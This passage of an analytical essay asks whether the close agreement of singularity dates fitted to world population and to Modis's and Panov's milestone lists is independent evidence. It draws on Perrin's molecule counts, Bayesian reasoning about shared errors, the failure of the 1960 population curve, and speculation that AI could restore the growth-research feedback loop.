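These figures are rough and probably overstate Korotayev's freedom, because different fits to one list tend to give related dates and he had sound reasons for preferring logarithms. But they suggest that the fitter's choices could raise the odds of a match about tenfold without any misconduct. A chance of a few per cent still calls for some explanation other than luck, so the objection weakens his result without refuting it.

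Choosing among possible dates is a bigger problem when people collect the dates afterwards. Turchin's four predictions leave out the 2005 date for world output and Johansen and Sornette's 2052, and he updated Panov's 2004 to 2024. With his margin of five years on either side of 2030, twelve random dates would almost certainly include three that agree.

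## Shared sources, shared causes and the weight of agreement

If the match between 2027, 2027 and 2029 isn't luck, the three fits may have measured one real date or erred in the same direction. Physicists faced a similar choice about atoms a little over a century ago. They were right to give agreement the weight they did, for reasons that also help in judging the singularity dates.

### Perrin's count of molecules

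Around 1900, some respected scientists still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction. The French physicist Jean Perrin set out to measure Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of any substance, such as 18 grams of water.

One of his methods used microscopic grains of resin in water. Water molecules knock the grains about and stop them from all settling on the bottom, so the grains thin out with height, much as air does above the ground:

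n(h) = n(0) · exp(−A · w · h/(R · T))

Here n(h) is the number of grains at height h, w is the weight of one grain in water, T is the temperature, R is the gas constant, which chemists already knew, and A is Avogadro's number. Perrin measured the rest and solved for A. He also measured how far the grains wandered in a given time, which a 1905 formula of Einstein's relates to A.

Other physicists had reached the same number without any resin. Max Planck calculated it from the spectrum of light that hot bodies give off. Ernest Rutherford and others counted the particles that radium emits and measured the helium gas that these particles become. In *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin collected thirteen values, including these:

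| Method | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Resin grains: thinning with height | 6.83 |
| Resin grains: distance wandered | 6.88 |
| Resin grains: rotation | 6.5 |
| Resin grains: diffusion | 6.9 |
| Light from hot bodies | 6.4 |
| Helium from radium | 6.4 |

All thirteen lie between 6.0 and 7.5, and the modern value is 6.02. If matter were continuous, there would be no such number, and we would have no reason to expect calculations about resin, radium and hot ovens to agree even to within a factor of a thousand.

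This was better evidence for the existence of molecules than for their exact number. The four results from resin grains are fairly close to one another, but they are all 8 to 15 per cent too high. The experiments used similar grains and similar measurements of their size, which probably gave them a common error. A physicist with only these four results would have been right to believe in molecules but too confident about their number. Agreement between singularity dates could likewise support a law, conclusion (a), without establishing the date, conclusion (b).

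Perrin's evidence was strong because all the methods estimated the same quantity, and physical theory specified how that quantity entered each formula. The methods' errors were also largely unrelated, since a mistake about the size of a resin grain can't affect a count of particles from radium. The experimenters also had little freedom to adjust the answer, because they couldn't simply pick another formula if they disliked a result.

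The singularity dates are weaker on all these points. The population date concerns a number of people and the milestone dates concern a rate, so they are the same quantity only if some theory connects them. There is also freedom in how the dates are calculated, since the choice of method alone moves Panov's date by 23 years.

### What counts as independent evidence

The philosopher William Whewell had called this kind of success a "consilience of inductions" in 1840, meaning that a theory that explains one class of facts turns out to explain a different class as well. Newton devised his theory of gravity to explain the orbits of planets and moons, and it also accounted for the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. Whewell thought that no theory with this kind of support had ever proved false. He was too optimistic, since another of his favourite examples was the wave theory of light, and physicists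 later gave up the ether in which its waves were supposed to travel.

Korotayev's case for a single law resembles consilience, but his law predicts much less. Newton could calculate the wobble of Earth's axis from the same law of gravity that governs the orbits. A hyperbola fitted to population predicts neither the constant nor the date for a milestone list, so the analyst has to fit both again. That leaves only the exponent and the match in dates as evidence for a single law.

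Later philosophers tried to say what "different" should mean. William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that a result is more trustworthy, or "robust", if several independent methods lead to it. He also warned that robustness can be an illusion. For example, biologists' mathematical models of natural selection between groups agreed that it was usually too weak to matter, partly because the models shared simplifying assumptions that were unfavourable to it.

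Repeated evidence of the same kind can support a hypothesis more strongly than varied evidence, as Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). Suppose an instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, in which case it is always right. Otherwise it gives a positive result at random one time in five. Two positive results from this one instrument are 7.25 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false (0.232 against 0.032). Two positive results from two separate instruments of this kind are only about 5 times as likely (0.36² against 0.16²). The single instrument gives stronger support because a random instrument rarely gives two positives in a row, so the second result is also evidence that the instrument is reliable.

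This exception doesn't apply to the milestone lists. It requires a bad instrument's errors to be random and independent each time, but the memory effect would bias every list in the same direction.

Jonah Schupbach's 2018 account is the most useful for the singularity dates. He argues that new evidence adds relevant variety if it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier evidence left open. For example, Robert Brown first studied the movement of small grains in water using particles from pollen, where the movement might have been a sign of life. He then saw the same movement in powdered minerals, which ruled out that explanation. Pollen from a different plant would have added almost nothing, because it would have left that explanation open.

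By this test, a second milestone list adds little to the first, because the main rival explanation, the memory effect, could explain Panov's list as easily as Modis's. The population series is free of that effect, but that doesn't show the lists are free of it too.

In 2017, Jacob Stegenga and Tarun Menon distinguished two kinds of independence. Lines of evidence are ontically independent if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. They are probabilistically independent if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result does not change the probability of the other. People often establish the first kind and assume the second. Stegenga and Menon showed that this assumption can be badly mistaken, and that ontically independent results can even support a hypothesis less together than one of them does alone.

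Korotayev's comparison of bibliographies establishes that the two milestone lists have the first kind of independence, at least in their sources. For the dates 2027 and 2029 to support each other, their errors would also have to be unrelated.

### Where the two lists overlap

Korotayev finds that the lists differ most between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, a period that has almost no influence on t*. The lists are much more alike from the invention of agriculture onwards.

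| Modis | Panov |
|---|---|
| Agriculture, 11,000 years ago | Neolithic revolution, 12,000–9,000 years ago |
| Writing and the first empires, about 2900 BCE | First cities and states, 4000–3000 BCE |
| Greek democracy and Buddha, about 440 BCE | New empires, Socrates and Buddha, 800–500 BCE |
| Fall of Rome and Muslim conquests, about 560 CE | Fall of Rome and spread of Islam, 400–630 CE |
| Renaissance and printing, about 1461 | Printing and early industry, 1450–1550 |
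| Industrial Revolution, 1775 | Steam and electricity, 1830–1840 |
| Modern physics, 1900 | none |
| DNA and the transistor, 1950 | Information revolution, 1950 |
| Internet, 1995 | End of the Communist bloc, global information, 1991 |

All eight of Panov's entries have a counterpart on Modis's list, which adds only 1900. Both lists end with a gap of a little over 40 years that starts in 1950. That gap strongly affects the singularity date from each fit, so any error in treating 1950 and the early 1990s as successive turning points affects both.

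The philosopher Oleg Trubitsyn questions several of these choices in his 2023 Russian article *Criticism of the justification of history acceleration with the help of synergetics and the concept of "Big History"*. He points out that the fall of the western Roman Empire and the rise of Islam made little difference even to China, let alone to the Americas. A compiler in another tradition might well have left them out. Modis and Panov read different books, but those books describe much the same European sequence of ancient, medieval and modern times.

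### What Panov took from Kapitsa

Panov's bibliography links more directly to the population series. One of his thirty sources is the physicist Sergei Kapitsa, who had his own theory of hyperbolic population growth. In *Модель роста населения земли и предвидимое будущее цивилизации*, an article on world population and the future of civilisation, Kapitsa treats the world's people as a single evolving system and hopes to build a general theory of human development from this.

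His model makes growth proportional to the square of the population, which is roughly the number of possible connections between people. It also divides history into periods that, as Trubitsyn explains, each contain about 9 to 10 billion lives, so the periods get shorter as the population grows.

Such a division has the population's singularity date built into it. If population follows C/x, where x is the time left before t*, and an average life lasts L years, then the number of lives between x₁ and x₂ is

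lives = (C/L) · ln(x₁/x₂)

Periods with equal numbers of lives therefore have equal ratios between x₁ and x₂. The boundaries between periods get closer together and converge on t*, the date from the population curve. For example, with Korotayev's C of 215 billion person-years and an average life of 22 years, the time left shrinks by a factor of 2.6 over a period of 9.5 billion lives, very close to the 2.67 that Panov found.

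The evidence suggests that Panov was influenced by Kapitsa but did not copy his periods. Copying them would have built the population date into Panov's list from the start. In his English article, Panov says his human milestones correspond to the periods adopted by Kapitsa and by the historian Igor Diakonov. He credits Kapitsa and Snooks with the idea that the intervals form a geometric series. He also cites Kapitsa's estimate that they shrink by a factor of 2.5 to 3.0, and presents his own figure of 2.67 as a more precise confirmation. But he does not cite Kapitsa for the date of any individual milestone. He cites Diakonov for all seven from the Neolithic revolution to 1950, and works on human evolution for the earlier human ones.

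Panov seems to have taken a pattern and a rough outline from Kapitsa, but not the dates. Diakonov may matter more because, according to Panov, Diakonov had already described an exponential acceleration of history since the Neolithic and inferred a "singularity of history" in the near future. Panov therefore cites a historian who expected the milestones to converge soon for seven of those that most affect his date.

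Panov also took his criteria for choosing events from Nazaretyan, and cited Snooks for the pattern he was testing. This undermines Nazaretyan's statement that Australian, Russian and American researchers had made their calculations "independently", because Panov was the Russian researcher and Snooks the Australian.

Trubitsyn goes further and argues that Kapitsa fitted his historical periods to the demographic model. Early population figures come mainly from calculations, so nobody can be sure whether a period held 9 billion lives rather than 6 or 12. Trubitsyn also finds the boundaries arbitrary, because *Homo sapiens* doesn't appear until the third period and the world wars have a period of their own. His argument is a reasonable inference, but he doesn't show how Kapitsa arrived at each boundary. The criticism doesn't apply to Modis, who used neither Kapitsa nor Diakonov.

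### A shared habit in choosing intervals

Compilers can make related errors without sharing a source. Sergey Tsirel of the Saint Petersburg Mining Institute proposes a mechanism in *Big History и Singularity как метафоры, гипотезы и прогноз* (2020). He thinks people confidently see two neighbouring things as different in scale only when one is at least 2.5 to 3 times as large as the other. He notes that geologists often sort rock layers, tectonic blocks and periods of time into classes whose sizes differ by factors of 2.5 to 4. A historian looking for major transitions may unknowingly do the same by choosing intervals that each look clearly shorter than the last.

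Panov objected in a letter that he had explicit criteria. Each revolution had to resolve a global crisis caused by the previously dominant form of life or society, and a chance meteorite would not count. Tsirel admires the criteria but doubts that the events meet them. James Watt's steam engine, for instance, responded to a shortage of wood in England and to the inefficiency of earlier pumps, which hardly amounted to a crisis of world civilisation. The end of the dinosaurs fits the criteria even less well, because most scientists attribute it to an asteroid. Tsirel therefore suspects that Panov, and Diakonov before him, followed the psychological rule without noticing.

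He also tested how irregular a list can be before it stops looking hyperbolic. In one artificial list, the ratio between neighbouring intervals varied at random from 1.45 to 10.25, and in another from 1.26 to 13.86. Neither the exponent nor the quality of the fit changed much. The exponent stayed very close to 1 even in a list where some intervals grew towards the present. When he made the ratio shrink steadily towards the present, the exponent rose to 1.15, but the fit was still excellent.

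Tsirel invented three alternative histories of population. He shifted the growth since 1800 to begin in 600, after an industrial revolution in antiquity, in 1380, after one in Song China, or in 2150, after one in Japan, and filled the gaps with smooth curves. The hyperbolic fit had an R² of 0.982 for the real history and 0.982, 0.987 and 0.984 for the invented ones. Hyperbolas can evidently fit very different histories, with singularities more than a thousand years apart, so good fits to two series are weak evidence that one law governs both.

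The psychological explanation is still a conjecture, since Tsirel didn't ask people to compile lists. He also believes that biological and social evolution really have accelerated, though less smoothly than the hyperbolas imply. A preferred ratio between intervals gives the lists similar shapes but doesn't by itself determine t*. The dates then agree if the compilers end their lists at about the same point, as Modis and Panov did.

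### More people, more inventions

The common pattern could also have a real cause. In Korotayev's explanation, more people make more inventions, so the rate of milestones is proportional to population and both have the same singularity date.

Fomin found that the intervals between milestones shrink by about the same factor as the population grows, but this adds little support for the link because it follows from the shared singularity date. On a hyperbola, population grows by a factor α as the time left before that date shrinks by α. If the intervals form a geometric series ending on the same date, they must also shrink by α, whatever its value. Korotayev reports that a list by Grinin, with almost twice as many transitions since the Neolithic, gives a factor of about 1.65 instead of 2.7 for both population and intervals. The matching factors therefore can't explain why the dates agree, and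 the explanation has to come from the claim about inventors.

Korotayev's correlation of 0.997 between population and the rate of Panov's milestones appears to support that claim directly. If the two are proportional, population multiplied by the years to the next milestone should be the same at every milestone. The next table shows this product, newly calculated from population estimates compiled by Michael Kremer, whose figures Korotayev also used, with interpolation between Kremer's dates.

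| Panov's milestone | Population (millions) | Years to the next | Product (billion person-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neolithic revolution, 8500 BCE | 4.3 | 5,000 | 21 |
| First cities, 3500 BCE | 9.9 | 2,850 | 28 |
| New empires, 650 BCE | 81 | 1,164 | 94 |
| Middle Ages, 515 CE | 196 | 985 | 193 |
| Early industry, 1500 | 425 | 335 | 142 |
| Steam and electricity, 1835 | 1,100 | 115 | 127 |
| Information revolution, 1950 | 2,516 | 41 | 103 |

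The correlation for these seven rows is 0.995 even though the product varies ninefold, because the figures for 1835 and 1950 are so much larger than the rest that they almost determine it. From 650 BCE onwards, the product varies only twofold, so rough proportionality is plausible for the last 2,700 years. It fails before that, unless the early population estimates are far too low. The same numbers are evidence against Kapitsa's claim that each period contained an equal number of lives, since the last column is roughly the total number of years that people lived in each period.

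The theory about inventors has some appeal because, as Kremer argued, an invention costs the same however many people use it, so a larger population also gets more from each one. Korotayev stresses that several researchers had reached this conclusion before anyone compared population with milestone lists. But many inventions came from a few, often small, places in particular periods, such as ancient Greece, Song China and industrial England, while far larger populations elsewhere contributed little. The theory may hold for the world as a whole over long periods, but it gives no reason to expect a correlation as high as 0.997.

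Korotayev, though, calls population growth and the growth traced by milestones closely connected sides of a single process. If he is right, the agreement between population and milestones would not be a coincidence, and it would support conclusion (a) for the human period. This can't be the whole explanation for lists that begin with the origin of life, but the human period is the part that fixes t*.

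It would give much less support to conclusion (b). Two clocks wired to the same master clock agree with each other whether or not the master clock is right. If milestones follow population, a temporary speedup in population growth also brings milestones closer together, and both fits then give a date that is too early. The two series would agree equally well whether the date were 2027 or 2080, so their agreement can't show which is correct.

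The date of the population singularity is also in some doubt. Tsirel, whom Korotayev names among the theory's developers, fitted a hyperbola to population from about 5000 BCE to the 1960s and got an exponent of 0.87 to 0.93 and a singularity between 2040 and 2070. If that fit is the better one, a theory in which milestones follow population predicts a later singularity for the milestones too, and the dates of 2027 and 2029 would need explaining.

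### How many estimates three fits are worth

Statisticians can express dependence as an effective number of estimates. Suppose that m estimates are equally precise and that the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. The average of the m estimates is then only as precise as the average of

m/(1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent ones. The formula follows from the variance of an average. Unrelated errors tend to cancel, which divides the variance by m, but the part of the error that all the estimates share stays at full size however many of them the analyst averages.

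For three estimates, with an illustrative standard error of 5.5 years each, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Effective number | Standard error of the average (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.5 |

At a correlation of 0.8, adding the two milestone fits to the population fit hardly improves on one fit alone. As the number of fits grows, the effective number of independent estimates approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation, so even a hundred lists with this correlation would count as only about 1.25 independent estimates.

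Nobody has measured the correlation between the errors in these fits. The value of 0.8 is an illustration, meaning that 80 per cent of the variance in the errors is common to all three. That seems reasonable for Modis and Panov, given how closely their recent milestones match. Whether it is reasonable between the population fit and either list of milestones depends on whether Korotayev's explanation is right. His theory makes the agreement less surprising and, for the same reason, lowers the number of independent estimates.

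### The match as evidence for a common date

Bayesian reasoning compares how probable an observation is under rival explanations. If a match between dates is ten times as probable under one explanation as under another, finding a match multiplies the odds in favor of the first by ten. All inputs in the comparison below are illustrative, and three dates count as a match if they fall within two years of one another.

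If a common date exists and each fit estimates it independently, with the standard error of 5.5 years from the 1960 population study, three estimates match only about 3.6 per cent of the time, because their errors normally scatter them further apart. Three unrelated dates, named in advance and spread evenly over 75 years, match about 0.2 per cent of the time. A match therefore favours a common date by about 17 to 1.

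Someone who had given the common date a 10 per cent chance beforehand would then raise that to about 65 per cent. This is the strongest form of the convergence claim.

But the ratio is very sensitive to the standard errors. Refitting Modis's list gave an error of about 16 years, and Panov's is unlikely to be smaller. With standard errors of 5.5 years for population and 16 for each milestone list, the probability of a match is only about 0.7 per cent, even if a common date exists. The ratio then falls to about 3, and the 10 per cent rises to 25 per cent. Close agreement between imprecise fits isn't strong evidence, because they would seldom agree that closely even if they were estimating the same date.

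Choosing the closest three dates from a larger set also lowers the likelihood ratio. Among twelve random dates, the chance that at least one set of three matches is about 31 per cent. Even if a common date guaranteed a match, the ratio would be only 1/0.31, or about 3. If three of the twelve dates were genuine estimates of a common date, with errors of 5.5 years, and the other nine were random, the probability of a match would be roughly 40 per cent. The ratio would then be about 1.3, which would raise a 10 per cent probability of a common date to about 13 per cent.

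This limit applies to people who collect published dates. Korotayev had less choice, so his own case falls somewhere between the two calculations.

These comparisons leave out errors that the fits share. If each fit has a standard error of 5.5 years and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the separate error in each fit is only about 2.5 years, and the three dates match about 17 per cent of the time. They match just as often when the shared error is large and all three dates are wrong by a similar amount as when it is small and the dates are about right.

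| Assumption (all inputs illustrative) | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| Common date, independent errors of 5.5 years | 3.6% |
| Common date, independent errors of 5.5, 16 and 16 years | 0.7% |
| Unrelated dates over 75 years | 0.2% |
| Errors of 5.5 years with a correlation of 0.8 | 17% |

On these figures, the match favours shared errors over independent measurement by nearly five to one. Stegenga and Menon had this kind of case in mind, where a second and third result can weaken the argument by suggesting a common source of error.

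The statistician Ronald Fisher applied similar reasoning to Gregor Mendel's pea experiments in 1936. He estimated that even if Mendel's theory was right, the probability of counts matching its predicted ratios as closely as Mendel's did was about 7 in 100,000. He concluded that someone had probably adjusted the data. The theory was correct, but the closeness of the counts was not good evidence for it.

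The singularity dates are a much less extreme case, and nothing suggests that anyone adjusted them. But they span only 2 years, while three independent estimates would typically span about 9 years if each had an error of 5.5 years, and about 22 if the errors were 5.5, 16 and 16 years. Overstated errors could explain such close agreement, but the published margin for population is more likely to be too small than too large. The remaining explanations are luck, selection and shared errors, and none of them makes 2027 or 2029 more likely to be right.

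## What the series have done since the fits were made

Von Foerster's date, 13 November 2026, has passed. UN projections put the world population that day at about 8.33 billion. The date was also the 115th anniversary of von Foerster's birth, which Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* takes as a further sign that he chose it playfully.

For more than thirty years after the paper appeared, the population ran ahead of the original curve, then fell behind. The forecast failed as a literal prediction, and newspapers treated it as a failure.

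### Population against its curve

The table compares UN figures with the 1960 formula and with Korotayev's rounded version, 215,000/(2027 − t). Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the 2026 projection from the 2024 edition of the UN's figures.

| Year | Curve of 1960 (billions) | Korotayev's version (billions) | UN figure (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
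| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 205 | 215 | 8.3 |

Writers disagree about when the population fell below the curve, largely because they use different curves. Korotayev says the early 1970s, and his curve was slightly too high by then. His constant is larger, so his curve is about 15 per cent above the original for most of this period. Measured against the original, the population was still ahead in 1987, when Stuart Umpleby published a piece in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds it ahead in 1994 as well. The historian Alan MacEachern puts the start of the lag at around 1993, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). The 1993 and 1994 dates hardly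 conflict, because the original curve and the UN figures cross at about that time.

The departure from the original curve appears earlier in growth rates than in totals. On that curve, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left before the singularity date, which gives 1.6 per cent in 1965 and 2.1 per cent in 1980. Actual growth was around 2 per cent in the 1960s but only about 1.8 per cent in the 1980s. Growth therefore fell below the curve's rate during the 1970s, but the population itself stayed above the curve until the 1990s.

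MacEachern also says that the curve was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s. That is a success for such a simple formula, though some of it was luck, because faster growth than the curve predicted in the 1960s offset slower growth later.

The formula is still wrong when its margin of error is taken into account. A simple hyperbola that reaches its singularity in 2032, the late end of the published range, and passes through the 1950 population of 2.5 billion gives more than 30 billion for 2026. Even exponential growth would have given too high a figure, since the three billion people of 1960, growing by a steady 2 per cent a year, would have become about 11 billion. The growth rate has fallen since the 1960s, to 0.83 per cent in 2026.

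In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Cohen dates the peak in the population growth rate to the early 1960s, while older estimates put it in 1968. Both dates are within a few years of von Foerster's 1960 article.

The demographer Dean Spears explains in the same piece why the acceleration couldn't last. Growth sped up because better nutrition, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, not because people were having many more of them. Death rates can fall only so far, and once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. This is a serious objection to the 1960 model, in which larger populations grow faster because they cooperate better. Cooperation may well have produced the medicine, but the equation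 omits the limit on how much that could increase population growth.

Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports, and dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* gives about 2.2 children per woman. Something close to their remedy therefore happened, mostly without the taxes on large families that they had mentioned. Their forecast was conditional on past growth continuing. That condition failed, so there is no longer any reason to expect something special of the population in 2026, although the failed forecast doesn't make their conditional statement false.

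The UN now expects world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an 80 per cent probability of a peak within this century, up from around 30 per cent a decade earlier. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a lower and earlier peak, of about 9 billion around 2056, and neither forecast is compatible with a return to the hyperbola.

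### Output and milestones

World output has also stopped following its fitted curve. Korotayev's squared hyperbola for output, with a singularity date of 2005, implies a yearly growth rate of 2/(2005 − t) in year t. This is 4.4 per cent in 1960, 5.7 per cent in 1970, 13 per cent in 1990 and 40 per cent in 2000. In World Bank figures, actual growth was a little over 5 per cent a year in the 1960s, about 4 per cent in the 1970s and about 3 per cent since 1980. Korotayev accepts this and gives 1973 as the turning point for both output and population.

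Milestones are harder to check because someone has to decide what counts, but the curve fitted to Modis's list does imply dates for future ones. The last milestone on the list, the internet, came in 1995, 34 years before 2029. The next gap should be 34/2.054, or about 17 years, so the next milestone should fall around 2012. Repeating the step gives further milestones in about 2020, 2024 and the second half of 2026. Each should be about as important as the Industrial Revolution or the invention of agriculture.

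Modis counts only one milestone in that time, the emergence of AI in 2023, so by his own judgement the list has fallen well behind the curve. Someone could defend the fit by adding image recognition by neural networks in 2012, the pandemic vaccines in 2020 and a new AI model for each predicted date after that, but these events are so recent that their importance is easy to overrate. A fair test would need people who don't know the predicted dates to choose the events, preferably some decades from now.

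### Three ways to read the date

The departures from the curves haven't settled the argument, because authors disagree about what a singularity date was supposed to mean.

The literal reading is that change really does become explosively fast near t*. Korotayev rejects this, and for population nobody could defend it now.

Korotayev argues that the real implication of the 1960 article was that the old pattern of growth "was about to come to an end". He is right that its authors didn't expect an infinite number of people, but they also argued for birth control because they feared that growth would carry on. Time's 1960 report on the article listed the conditions behind it, including no nuclear war and an unlimited food supply. The authors were warning about what would happen if nobody acted, which is different from predicting that the trend was about to end.

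This reading also has a mathematical problem. Every hyperbola has to fail before its singularity date, so a break before that date was certain whether the date was 2027 or 2080. The reading is informative only if it includes a reason for the break to come at a particular time.

Such a reason is easy to construct for population. Suppose that population can at most double in a generation of 25 years. On a simple hyperbola the next doubling takes half the time left, so the curve becomes impossible once fewer than 50 years remain before the singularity date, or after 1977. This is a real prediction, and it is close to what happened. But the limit is only rough, because some countries have doubled faster. It also wasn't what slowed growth, since couples chose to have fewer children than they could have raised.

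A third group of authors treats the date as the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, where the growth of complexity is fastest and begins to slow. A hyperbola fitted to the first half of such a curve will seem to head for infinity somewhere near the midpoint. LePoire points out that only half of the discoveries have been made at the midpoint of such a learning curve. Modis puts the fastest change at around 2000, and Panov turned to the slowdown of science and technology soon after calculating his date of 2004.

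Korotayev also prefers this reading, but he is vague about the timing. He concludes that the singularity point indicates an inflection after which evolution will begin to slow, but a few pages earlier he says that the slowdown had already begun a few decades before that point. The earlier statement fits the population figures better. In every decade from the 1980s to the 2010s, the world added an average of 84 to 88 million people a year, and it is now adding about 69 million. The steepest part of the population curve is therefore past, and the curve has no feature that distinguishes 2027 from other years.

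| Reading of t* | Outcomes that fit it | What would make it testable |
|---|---|---|
| Literal explosion | A sharp acceleration by about 2029 | A stated growth rate for one quantity, such as world output doubling within five years |
| The trend must break | Any departure from the curve before t* | The number of years before t* at which the break comes, with a reason |
| Midpoint of a slowdown | Slower change after t*, or from some decades before it | The quantity that peaks, the year of the peak and the speed of the decline |

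Together, the three readings fit almost any outcome. A technological upheaval in 2028 would fit the first, steady growth would fit the second, and a decline in the pace of discovery would fit the third. An author who keeps all three available can't be wrong about the date, but makes no prediction about what will happen. Each reading is reasonable on its own if someone commits to it in advance, and the third has the best record so far.

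Models that can change regime have the same weakness. Britské listy's *Nový matematický scénář připouští pád globální populace po roce 2064* (2026) describes a new population model in which a single parameter switches between explosive and slowing growth. The model reproduces both the rapid expansion of the industrial era and the slower growth since 1970, and its basic version has no future singularity. It describes the past neatly, but using it to forecast the next change of regime would require knowing in advance when the parameter will change.

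### Why the acceleration may have stopped

Scott Alexander's essay *1960* (Slate Star Codex, 2019), the most interesting attempt to connect these curves with AI, starts by accepting that they failed. It came out of a conversation with Paul Christiano, whom Alexander credits with most of its good ideas. Alexander labels the essay "very speculative".

The argument begins with the feedback loop between population and invention that Korotayev and Kremer also rely on. While the loop worked, the world economy's doubling time kept falling, but it stopped falling around 1960.

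Alexander and Christiano think the loop broke at the step where more wealth leads to more people. Population can't grow without limit however rich the world becomes, and richer parents began to have fewer children. Machines partly made up for this, since one person with a tractor can do the work of many. But machines didn't invent things, so the extra output no longer brought a matching increase in the number of inventors, and the economy kept growing, but no longer at an ever faster rate.

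On this view, the Industrial Revolution was less of a break than it looks, because world output stayed on the same accelerating path, although growth began to raise incomes as well as population. The evidence is mixed. Alexander admits that the view depends on inspecting heavily transformed graphs and setting aside outliers. British figures follow a hyperbola only from about 1650 to 1850, and Yakovenko's fits to world population show a sharp change around 1700.

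Alexander is also too confident about how stable the old trend was. He writes that an ancient Egyptian, a Roman or a Victorian could have drawn the graph from the data of the day and found it heading for the early twenty-first century, give or take a century or two. But his graph measures time as years before 2020, on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, ancient points would lie in almost the same place whether the singularity date were 2020 or 2220, so they can't show which date the trend pointed to. Yakovenko's fit to the population before 1700 gives a singularity date of 3130.

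The explanation for the break doesn't depend on that claim. It also fits the timing reasonably well, since growth in population and in output stopped accelerating within about fifteen years of each other, but this doesn't prove the cause. As Alexander himself mentions, research may also have become harder as people made the easier discoveries. That would slow growth even if the number of researchers kept rising.

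AI could restore the feedback between economic growth and research, because it may let spending increase the number of researchers without waiting for the population to grow. If a richer world can buy more computing power, and computing power can do research, then growth funds more research and research speeds up growth. The AI systems wouldn't have to be much cleverer than people, as long as the amount of research kept rising with the amount spent.

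A reader objected that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it replaced them. Alexander agreed but doubted that this would be enough, because the feedback loop works only if more money keeps buying more research. If one AI assistant doubles a researcher's output, a second may add very little because the human is still the bottleneck.

### A restored loop would have a new date

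If AI does restore the feedback, the earlier formula, t* = t0 + 1/(B · g0), gives the new singularity date. Here t0 is the year the feedback resumes, and g0 is the growth rate of output in that year. The next table assumes the feedback resumes in 2027.

| Growth when the feedback resumes | Date if B = 1 | Date if B = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2060 | 2088 |
| 10% a year | 2037 | 2045 |
| 30% a year | 2030 | 2033 |

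None of these dates is 2027 or 2029. To get 2029 with B at 1, the world economy would already have to be growing by 50 per cent a year in 2027. The old curves reached infinity in the 2020s, but that depended on growth continuing to accelerate after 1960, which it didn't. If the feedback returns, growth will accelerate from a lower rate than the old curves projected, so the singularity date will be later.

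The exponent would probably be different as well. In the old loop it depended on how quickly people turned food into children and how often they had useful ideas, while in the new one it would depend on the cost of chips and electricity and on how much harder research becomes as it advances. Anyone who wants a date for the new loop would have to estimate the new exponent from a short series of new data, which is difficult.

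By late 2026, AI systems were helping with the research and programming that go into their successors, so part of the feedback loop existed in some form. But the share of this work that AI does is a poor measure of the feedback, because a company could hand over most of its programming to AI and advance no faster if experiments, computing power or human decisions held it back. Better evidence would be that extra spending on AI research produced a proportionate increase in discoveries, and that growth in the wider economy rose as a result. World output is growing by about 3 per cent a year, with no sign of such a rise.

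Turchin's suggestion to count people and computers together is another way to keep the old date. For the combined total to stay on Korotayev's curve, computers would have had to count as 1.8 billion people in 2000, 23 billion in 2020 and 207 billion in 2026. Some exchange rate between computers and people could no doubt produce any one of these figures, but nobody proposed a rate in advance, and choosing one to fill the gap would only guarantee the fit.

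An AI breakthrough between 2027 and 2029 would be only limited evidence that a law of history had set the date. People have forecast a breakthrough in those years from trends in hardware and in the abilities of AI systems, without using population figures or the date of the first mammals. Suppose, for illustration, that those trends give it a 30 per cent chance without such a law, and that the law would make it certain. Seeing the breakthrough would then multiply the odds in favour of the law by about 3.3. Someone who had given the law a 2 per cent chance would raise that to about 6 per cent. This calculation still overstates the support, because it ignores that population and output had left their curves decades earlier, although such a law required both to keep accelerating.
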